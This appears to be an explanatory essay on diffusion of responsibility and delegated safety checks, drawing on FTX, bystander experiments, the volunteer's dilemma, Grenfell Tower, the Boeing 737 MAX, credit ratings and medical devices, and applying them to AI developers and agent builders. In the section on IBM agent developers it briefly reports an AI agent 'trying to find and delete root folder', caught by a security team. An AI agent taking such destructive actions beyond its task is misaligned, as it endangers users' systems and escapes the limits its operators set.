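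A later investor or an ordinary customer could see the famous names but not what any of them had examined, which was Carol's situation too. It's hard to say how much the big investors copied each other. Temasek, which put in $275 million, said it had spent about eight months on its own checks and reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit. If so, it did much more than copy others. But investors who each do months of work can still make the same mistake if they all rely on what the company tells them. FTX was probably part cascade and part common source, and either way the customer was wrong to count the investors as separate checks.

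### Are AI developers copying each other?

AI developers would be in a cascade only if they had evidence of their own and set it aside because others had gone ahead. Outsiders can't observe this directly. They can more easily check whether public statements about AI risk spread from one company to the next.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US securities regulator, the SEC. Every company had been involved in at least one incident in which an AI system caused harm. The researchers used AI models to record which of 24 types of AI risk each company disclosed to investors, and checked samples against a human coder. If companies learn from the first to disclose a risk, disclosure should spread gradually from that company to others. If they respond to a common event, they should start disclosing the risk at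 about the same time, whichever company was first.

Microsoft disclosed five types of risk in August 2018, including discrimination and false information. More than four years later, each of the five appeared in the filings of at most 5% of companies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the share of companies that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of that year to 46% two years later. Companies began disclosing a type of risk on 972 occasions, 94% of them in 2023 or later and 27% in the first quarter of 2024 alone. The researchers conclude that companies began disclosing these risks together after ChatGPT rather than following the early disclosers.

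This is good evidence against a slow cascade that began with Microsoft. It is weaker evidence against a fast one that began with ChatGPT, since companies writing their annual reports in early 2024 could easily have looked at what their competitors were writing. The researchers say that incidents at other companies were too frequent to separate the effect of peer learning from that of the common shock. The study is also about disclosure, which is much easier than deciding not to build something, and it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not SEC registrants. So it can't show what happens among the leading developers, but it is a good reason not to assume that companies that act alike are imitating each other.

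I find the omissions more telling than the timing.

By the third quarter of 2026, 57% of companies disclosed some AI harm, but no more than 2% disclosed disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, or the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues explain this by the rule that companies follow, which is to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Harms to the public at large rarely cost the company anything. Hundreds of companies can apply this rule separately and honestly and all leave out the same harms, so their silence about a risk is hardly more reassuring than one company's silence.

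AI developers also have plenty in common. They train the same broad type of neural network by similar methods and compete on many of the same public benchmarks. Staff move between them, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. If one company's methods can't reveal a danger, the others' may well miss it too. They also face the same incentives. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a large enough market race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, so all could go ahead even if each had its own evidence of danger. But rival developers have a motive to find fault with each other's models, while FTX's investors had no such motive to find fault with each other's reports.

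Common causes seem a better explanation than a cascade, since each developer tests its own models and has its own strong reasons to proceed. But there is little direct evidence on how often their errors coincide. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. In a cascade, somebody already has the missing evidence, and publishing test results would reveal it. If all the developers have the same blind spot, publishing would only produce five similar reassuring reports, and somebody would have to look with different methods. If the cause is commercial pressure, the developers may already know about the danger.

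### Would markets show the danger?

Financial markets seem to avoid these problems. Traders profit from disagreeing with the crowd when the crowd is wrong, and they can adjust how much they buy or sell, so prices should reflect private evidence that a yes-or-no decision would hide. By this argument, if AI were likely to kill everyone, market prices would reflect that risk.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed, first in a forum post and then in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to judge whether investors expect transformative AI. These rates should rise whether people expect a boom or fear extinction, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer or dead soon. With less money available to lend, borrowers have to pay more interest. Share prices are a poor guide because a boom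 might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

The standard formula for the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *σg*, where *g* is the growth rate and *σ* reflects how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. *ρ* is how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would take the real rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

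Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what a coming explosion in growth would imply. The 10-year real rate had reached 2.95% by early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Halperin suspects that monetary policy explains much of the rise since the pandemic, and says that borrowing for data centers is probably adding to it. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the increase in 10-year rates between February and September 2026 was in real rates, but did not offer a cause.

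These rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect near-certain doom, or 30% growth, in the next few years. They are much less useful for judging smaller risks. In the formula, a 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the real rate. If the whole rise in the 10-year rate since 2022 were due to fear of extinction, it would amount to a risk of about 13% over ten years. There is no good reason to read the rise that way, but an unremarkable interest rate could include a risk that large. A 3% risk over the decade would add only 0.3 points. The 10-year real rate rose by about that much between November 6 and 16, 2026, according to figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

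The link between extinction risk and interest rates is also mostly theoretical. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies that test it directly, so they rely on evidence about individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. They also point out that a disaster people expect to survive can lower rates by giving them a reason to save. Investors who feared both extinction and lesser catastrophes might therefore change rates very little.

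Other economists doubt the part about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In Maresca's model, investors differ from one another, and AI that automates most human labor raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. If the model is right, low rates don't even show that investors expect AI to be unimportant.

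The movement of interest rates around AI news fits poorly with the simple theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They checked that no three releases drove the results, and compared them with yields around other economic events. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

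Under a standard model, the fall in bond yields after the average release implies that investors lowered either their growth expectations or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, the latter by about 0.1 percentage points. An "extreme outcome" here means either extinction or an economy of unlimited plenty, and bond prices can't distinguish the two, so the result doesn't show that investors found the new models reassuring. Yields may also have fallen because AI profits go to wealthy households that save a lot, which raises demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a reply co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that falling yields need not mean lower growth expectations. As Andrews and Farboodi describe this view, good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. They say their data can't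 decide between the explanations.

Traders can share blind spots, and the S&P analyst who said that the end of civilization doesn't really come up in meetings may be typical. Normally, someone who noticed such an oversight would get rich by correcting it. Chow and colleagues estimate that if markets are wrong about AI, there is easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. But a trader who bets on higher rates because of extinction risk profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. That weakens the usual reason for expecting the price to be right.

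## Why do people assume that someone else has checked?

In a cascade, people reason from what others chose, as an investor does when copying a famous fund. People also rely on checks they have no evidence of, because many others could have made them. Psychologists have studied one reason for this, diffusion of responsibility, which is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act too.

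### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that at least 38 witnesses had watched and done nothing. Researchers have since questioned that account, but it led two psychologists to ask whether the number of witnesses could explain why people don't help.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he started to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. The voices each student heard were recordings, and only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. Some students believed that they alone could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening.

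Of the students who thought they were alone, 85% left their room to get help before his microphone cut out, about two minutes in. The figure was 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but the drop is large.

Darley and Latané suggested that each listener in a group feels only part of the responsibility and expects only part of the blame. Listeners who can't observe the others can also tell themselves that "somebody else must be doing something". That assumption is close to the attention premise, applied to strangers on an intercom. The students who stayed put didn't seem indifferent, since many had trembling hands and they often asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Students in the larger groups also said that the presence of others hadn't affected what they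 did, so people who are relying on somebody else may not realize it.

The man having the seizure needed only one person to help. If everyone in a group behaved as these students did, the chance that at least one would go for help before the microphone cut out would be 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. Four extra listeners therefore didn't improve his chances overall, and they reduced his chances of getting help early. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had gone for help was about 50% with one listener, but the calculated chance with five was zero.

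The basic effect has held up. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results from over 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, and they suggest this is because people recognize such emergencies faster and more clearly as real.

Victims seem much more likely to get help on real streets than in the laboratory. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) analyzes security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. This doesn't contradict the earlier work, because most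 bystanders did nothing. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than four intervened.

Neither result applies directly to technical checks. Everyone on a street can see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in, so a bystander who was counting on the others soon finds out that they haven't moved. A flaw in a building or an AI model is usually invisible, specialists may need months to find it, and outsiders can't tell a finished check from one that nobody started. The intercom experiment is more similar in that respect, but anyone can walk down a corridor to fetch help, whereas few people can test a wall for fire safety. Firms also have contracts and inspectors, and can ask each other for test results. So the 31% figure can't be used to estimate how often firms check. The experiments do give a reason to doubt that ten possible checkers are ten times as good as one, particularly when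 none of them can see what the others are doing.

### The volunteer's dilemma

A check can also go undone because it costs money and everyone would prefer somebody else to pay. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this as a game and links it to Darley and Latané's work. Each of *N* parties gains *U* if at least one of them does a job, and any party that does it pays *K*, which is less than *U*. They decide at the same time, without talking.

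A party on its own would always do the check. With several parties, it can't be stable for everyone to check, because each could save the cost by leaving it to the others. It can't be stable for nobody to check either, because then each would rather do it alone. If all the parties behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to check with probability

*p* = 1 − (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

At that probability, the chance that all the others fail to check is *K*/*U*. A party that skips the check therefore expects to lose as much as it saves, and has no reason to change its behaviour. The chance that nobody checks is (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

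Suppose that checking costs a fifth of what it is worth to each party. With two parties, each checks 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4%. With ten, each checks only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 17%. That chance approaches 20% as the number of parties grows. If checking instead costs four-fifths of what it is worth to each party, the chance that nobody checks is 64% with two parties and 78% with ten. If checking costs more than it is worth to any single party, nobody checks, even if the check is worth many times its cost to the ten of them together.

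The parties could do better without much more effort. If each of the ten in the first example checked 35% of the time, the chance that nobody checked would be about 1%, and all of them would be better off on average. But each would then be tempted to check less, which is why it's a dilemma. An easier solution is to agree in advance who will check.

Experiments support only half of this theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, whereas the theory predicts they would be more likely to. People behave less predictably than the equilibrium requires, so a large group is likely to include someone who volunteers when the theory predicts they won't.

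A field experiment by Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, was more encouraging still. They hired over 2,000 people online to rate forum comments for hate speech, then told each worker that the team needed one volunteer to rate 30 more and that everyone on the team would get a €0.90 bonus if somebody did. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. About 93% could recall their team's size, so few had overlooked it. At those rates, a team of 30 would practically never go without a volunteer.

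Team size did matter when the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no importance beyond the bonus. People who believe in the purpose of a job seem to think much less about who else might do it. That is good news for checks that staff consider important. However, the researchers directly asked every worker in this experiment to do a short, well-defined task. When a firm assumes that another firm has tested something, often nobody has asked it to run the test itself, and the test may be long and hard to define.

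### Many hands

Knowledge of a problem can fail to reach managers in much the same way. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, asked why managers can remain unaware of things that all their frontline staff know. According to Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school, they surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three studies, people were less willing to raise a problem if they thought colleagues also knew about it, even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and expected it to help. The person who decides to go ahead may therefore be the only one who doesn't know about the problem, so outsiders who assume "the company" knows may be only partly right.

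In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the related "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson was concerned with assigning blame afterwards, but the problem also matters beforehand, because people have less reason to make a check if they don't expect anyone to hold them responsible for skipping it.

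Engineers usually protect a system with redundancy, meaning several safeguards in case one fails. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studies accidents with nuclear weapons, argued in 2004 that this can backfire when the safeguards are people, because a guard who knows about a second guard may pay less attention. He also argued that extra guards bring new ways for things to go wrong (one of them might be a thief), and that an organisation that feels well protected may take bigger risks.

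Suppose one guard catches 90% of intruders and misses 10%. Two equally alert guards who made independent mistakes would miss only 1%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches 80%, together they miss 4%, which is still better than one guard. But if each catches only 65%, they miss about 12%, and the site would have been safer with the one guard. They break even with one guard when each catches about 68%. So a second check is usually worth having, unless the people making the first one come to rely on it heavily. This can happen even when their mistakes are independent, so it is a separate problem from the shared blind spots that weaken the evidence from several developers.

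### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of public housing in west London. On 14 June 2017, a fire that started in a fridge-freezer spread from a kitchen to the outside wall and quickly up the building, killing 72 people. A refurbishment in 2015–16 had covered the tower in aluminium composite panels, made of two thin metal sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that all the deaths were avoidable.

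A resident who wondered about the new cladding could have listed many people whose job included fire safety. The tower's landlord was a tenant management organisation that ran housing for the local council. The landlord had an architect, Studio E, and a specialist fire engineer, Exova. The main contractor, Rydon, employed a cladding specialist, Harley. The council's building control department had to make sure the design complied with the building regulations, and the panels had a certificate from an independent body.

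Inside Housing reported that Studio E was responsible for designing the outside wall and choosing the materials. Studio E told the inquiry that its role was to guide the building's appearance and that others were responsible for fire safety. The inquiry disagreed, finding that a reasonably competent architect would have recognized that the panels were dangerous and warned the landlord, according to Dezeen.

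Exova's job was to write a fire safety strategy for the refurbished tower, but it produced only a draft, and none of the people responsible for drafting it visited the building. The draft stated that the changes would not make fire spread over the outside any worse and that a later version would confirm this by analysis, but Exova never produced that version. The draft showed that the analysis had not yet been done, but anyone who knew only that a fire engineer had written a report would have assumed that it had.

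Exova said it had no part in selecting or approving the cladding. Its lawyer said that Rydon had "consciously and deliberately" left Exova out of the design team and that Exova was later "frozen out" of the project, according to ITV News' *Grenfell Tower final report* (2024). The inquiry nevertheless found that Exova bore considerable responsibility for the state of the building.

The inquiry's report said that Studio E, Rydon and Harley had each "assumed that someone else was responsible" for matters affecting fire safety. Rydon had won the contract in 2014 with the lowest bid. According to Construction Management, the inquiry called it "complacent about the need for fire engineering advice" and found that it didn't have a clear idea of which of its contractors was responsible for what. Harley, which supplied the cladding expertise, seems to have thought it needn't concern itself much with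 fire because the others on the project, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe. Building control failed to do so.

The certificate was also unreliable. The inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had for years deliberately concealed how dangerous they were when folded into box-like "cassettes", the form used at Grenfell. Tests had shown that cassettes burned far worse than flat panels, but Arconic kept those results from the British Board of Agrément, which certified the product. The certifier that designers could rely on was itself relying on the manufacturer, the one party that had the evidence and a reason to hide it.

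After a disaster, every firm involved has an obvious motive to say that it trusted somebody else, so what the firms told the inquiry is weak evidence of what they believed at the time. The missing work is better evidence. Nobody completed the fire strategy, and nobody on the project established that these panels were safe on a building of that height. The resident's list had at least six names on it, and on the question that mattered it contained no sound check at all. It would also be wrong to put everything down to diffusion of responsibility, since Arconic's concealment was a different kind of failure. But it could do so much damage partly because no one further along the chain tested the claim for themselves. (US regulators' reliance on Boeing over the 737 MAX raises a similar problem.)

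### Who checks an AI product?

An AI product often passes through several firms too. A developer trains a model, another firm builds it into an application with access to tools and data, and a customer uses the application. The developer can't test every product that others will make with its model, so it has to leave some of the checking to them. The application builder has little chance to examine how the model was trained, and tends to assume that it is basically sound. Customers may assume that both firms have done their share of the checking, much as the participants in the British focus groups assumed that somebody would "inspect" AI products.

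Each of these assumptions is fairly reasonable by itself, but they are a problem when a risk comes from a combination of factors. A model that occasionally misreads an instruction is a nuisance in a chat window but a serious danger if it has permission to delete files.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency*, each from a different product team building agents (AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks with some independence). Fifteen described having limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. One said he was "the tech guy", that all he could do was make the product as reproducible as possible, and that anything beyond that was the organisation's responsibility. Another had found that a different team's tool introduced a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority for them",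 so the developer's own team had to look for a workaround.

Fourteen of the 35 developers judged how urgent a risk was partly by how much they trusted the underlying model, tools and other components, and they tended to rank a risk lower when they trusted those components. One was less worried about an agent making up tool calls because agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". Lee and colleagues say the developers based this trust on the evidence they had. But a mistake in that evidence would affect many products at once, and the developers would be paying attention to other risks.

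Some developers instead placed responsibility on the user. One described an agent as "just a tool for the office worker", who would be to blame if it didn't work well. Another took the opposite view, that nobody should fire an employee for an agent's mistake. If the developer expects the user to catch errors and the user expects the developer to have removed them, neither may check very carefully.

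Nine developers said the field was too new to have established practices or clear lines of responsibility. Many teams used a second AI model to check the first, but 17 developers worried that such controls were themselves inconsistent. Using a second model avoids Sagan's problem of guards who slack off, but similar models can miss the same errors.

All the interviewees worked for one company and had experience with these risks, so they were probably more alert than most builders. They talked far more about everyday product failures than about catastrophes. One described a separate check that worked, in which a cybersecurity team caught an agent "trying to find and delete root folder", which could have wrecked the computer it was running on. Security was that team's job, and this kind of clear assignment was missing at Grenfell.

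Experts largely agree on who should do the checking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated seven kinds of actor on their responsibility for and vulnerability to 24 AI risks. Developers of general-purpose models received a typical responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. AI users and the wider public mostly scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability but at most about 3 for responsibility. One expert wrote that "affected stakeholders lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk."

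Saeri and colleagues asked who should deal with the risks, not who does. The answer names two groups, and each can wait for the other to act. One expert thought that governance actors had even more responsibility than private companies, while another wanted the emphasis on "upstream" actors and compared AI developers to social media platforms.

As Saeri and colleagues point out, the public is also the most exposed in aviation and medicine, where engineers and regulators do most of the prevention. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give them strong reasons to do this work, but comparable rules for AI are new or absent. Without such rules, a check in the volunteer's dilemma is worth less to the party that would have to pay for it. If two parties each count only two-fifths of the benefit because the rest goes to other people, the cost of a check rises from one-fifth to one-half of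 its value to each of them, and the chance that neither makes it rises from 4% to 25%.

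## What happened when regulators relied on the industry's own checks?

Regulators rarely do all the checking themselves. They may accept the company's own tests, an earlier approval of something similar, or the opinion of a private firm that the company pays. People who doubt a plane maker's word can often rely on the aviation authority, which has no stake in the plane's sales, but the authority's approval may itself be based partly on the maker's tests.

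Regulators have good reasons to rely on the industry's own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers do part of its certification work for more than 50 years. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA has limited staff, and a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. A regulator that did everything itself would have to hire many of those engineers away from the industry. It would probably also take longer to approve new designs, including ones safer than those they replace.

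Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work to manufacturers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged and supervises the work. The company is meant to certify the familiar, low-risk parts of a design, while the regulator keeps whatever is new or critical to safety.

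### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing chose to update the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, rather than design a new plane. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains that updating the 737 was faster and cheaper, and would spare airlines the cost of training their pilots in simulators.

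The new plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It activated based on readings from a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air.

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the House committee, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after this change or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed.

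The joint review found a gap in the earlier analysis too. Boeing's engineers had considered only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor gave no reading and the other gave a false one. They had already rated this combination as catastrophic, so they didn't update the analysis when they added MCAS. They therefore missed what could follow from a single false reading, which is what set off MCAS in both crashes.

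Some people at Boeing noticed the danger. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives, employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, knew about this test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The following year, in answer to a similar question, a colleague said MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty, but it did not do so in either crash.

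Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of two senior managers who approved the 2016 redesign. He told the committee's staff that he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly. He had relied on the engineers' advice. An outsider who trusted Boeing's approval was therefore trusting someone who had assumed that others had checked.

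### What the regulators knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed but poorly understood how it had changed. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it externally as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had placed 200 firm orders and held options on 191 more planes, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

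The FAA also handed more and more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. At first it kept approval of the safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated that too in the last months before certification. The office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 people doing delegated work. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, an FAA official who hadn't heard about the redesign agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

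Boeing says that it told the FAA about the expanded MCAS system many times and that FAA staff saw it working in flight tests. The House committee accepts that some communications mentioned it. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Democratic staff wrote the committee's report and that Republican members called it "partisan". But the joint review also found that the certification papers didn't show the FAA's specialists how MCAS worked, and the US transportation department's Inspector General reached a similar conclusion. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that the FAA lacked "a complete understanding" of Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

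Passengers outside the United States depended on Boeing's checks through both the FAA and their own regulators. Aviation authorities usually review and accept the work of the country where a plane was designed instead of repeating it. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* refers to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among them. The Boeing employees who met in 2013 also agreed that their presentation to Europe's regulator should describe MCAS as part of speed trim. Approvals from several countries could therefore look independent even though they relied largely on one company's analysis, much as FTX's investors relied on what FTX told them.

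On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for handling such a failure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed for much the same reason and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did on 13 March.

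The attention premise failed at the FAA before certification, because nobody there examined the version of MCAS that went into service. Responsiveness failed at Boeing, where warnings did not lead to a safer design. It arguably also failed at the FAA after the first crash, when the agency had an alarming estimate of the risk but judged that it could wait for the software fix.

The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. The faults the FAA (2022) reviewed included MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabilizer. The new version compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and lets pilots overpower it. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that restricts delegation of critical design features and requires manufacturers to disclose more about them. The Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them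 all. The Inspector General still thought it unclear whether the agency's oversight could catch the next serious problem at Boeing.

### Triple-A mortgage securities

Financial regulators wrote private agencies' credit ratings into their own rules. A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the highest grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash of 2008, described how a 2001 rule tied banks' capital requirements to these grades. A US bank that held $100 of mortgage securities needed only $1.60 of capital to absorb losses on them if they were rated triple-A or double-A, but $16 if they were rated BB.

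The rule gave banks a strong reason to want high ratings, and the companies that created the securities chose and paid the agency that rated them. If they disliked one agency's rating, they could take their next deal to another. At Moody's, one of the three main agencies, revenue from rating such complex products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006.

Each party also relied on another's checks. Investors and bank regulators relied on the rating. Moody's relied on lenders' information about the borrowers and did not examine a sample of the loans. When banks repackaged slices of mortgage securities into new securities, Moody's rated the new ones largely on the basis of the slices' existing ratings. An error in judging the original mortgages could therefore pass through two rounds of ratings without anyone rechecking the mortgages.

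Moody's considered the risk of default, so its failure was mainly one of competence. Its model gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. Moody's had no model designed for subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) until late 2006, by which time it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. The other agencies were similarly optimistic about house prices, so a second triple-A rating from one of them added little reassurance. Banks knew the agencies' models well enough to design securities that would only just earn a triple-A rating.

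In 2006 Moody's gave its triple-A rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. The four Republican members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission refused to endorse its report, but three of them, like the report, listed failures in credit rating among the causes of the crisis.

The 83% figure makes the ratings look somewhat worse than they were, because a downgraded security can still pay most or all of what investors are owed. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig examined privately issued mortgage securities sold up to 2008 and found that those rated triple-A had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. That loss would be mild for most investments, but a bank that held only $1.60 of capital against each $100 could not cover a $2.30 loss with that capital. Regulators had set the capital requirement on the assumption that the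 triple-A ratings were accurate.

In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The companies that issue securities still usually pay for the ratings.

### A hip that resembled other hips

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often allows a medical device to be sold because it resembles an earlier one. Since 1976, makers of the riskiest new devices have generally had to show that the devices are safe and effective, often with clinical trials. Most other devices that need review go through a quicker route called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate.

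Congress had let devices already on sale before 1976 stay on the market, and the 510(k) route gave their competitors a fair chance to sell similar products. But the FDA had never systematically reviewed most of those older devices. A new device could also cite its similarity to one that had itself reached the market by citing another. Each device might differ only slightly from the one before it, while the last in the chain differed greatly from the first. A maker could even cite a product that another company had voluntarily recalled. The US Supreme Court noted in 1996 that a full review took about 1,200 hours and a 510(k) review about 20.

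In 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, without a clinical trial. Wear between the metal ball and metal cup in such hips can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after figures from a British registry showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the recalled ASR hips worldwide, including a related model that the FDA never approved. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced the ASR XL's chain of predicates, the earlier devices used to justify clearing new ones, through 95 devices over more than five decades.

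The surgeon relied on the FDA's clearance of the hip, and the FDA relied on the hip's resemblance to earlier hips, many of which it had cleared because they resembled others. A patient would naturally assume that the FDA had checked whether the hip was safe, but the reviewers' main task was to decide whether two devices were alike. Every reviewer could have done that properly and found no danger. The attention premise failed because of how the law defined the task, so better reviewers would have helped only a little.

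The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, to assess the 510(k) route. In 2011 the institute concluded that comparing a new device with earlier ones could not, in general, establish that the new one was safe and effective, and that the FDA should replace the route instead of trying to repair it. The institute did not say that devices already on the market were generally unsafe. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, replied that the agency was open to improvements but did not think it should eliminate the route. The route still exists, but since 2016 the FDA has required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

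### Delegation that worked

All three cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often delegation fails. Barkett and colleagues use the MAX as a warning about AI developers that set and run their own safety tests (some AI laws also rely on developers' reports). They acknowledge that their own examples, chosen for their detailed records, show how such failures happen, "not how often they end in failure".

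Aviation's excellent overall safety record is evidence against the view that companies can never be trusted to check their own work. The House committee reports that US airlines made between 10.5 and 11 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, with one passenger death in the whole period. The joint review gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Delegation was extensive from 2010 to 2018, and in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* criticizes the FAA but begins by calling its safety record historically excellent.

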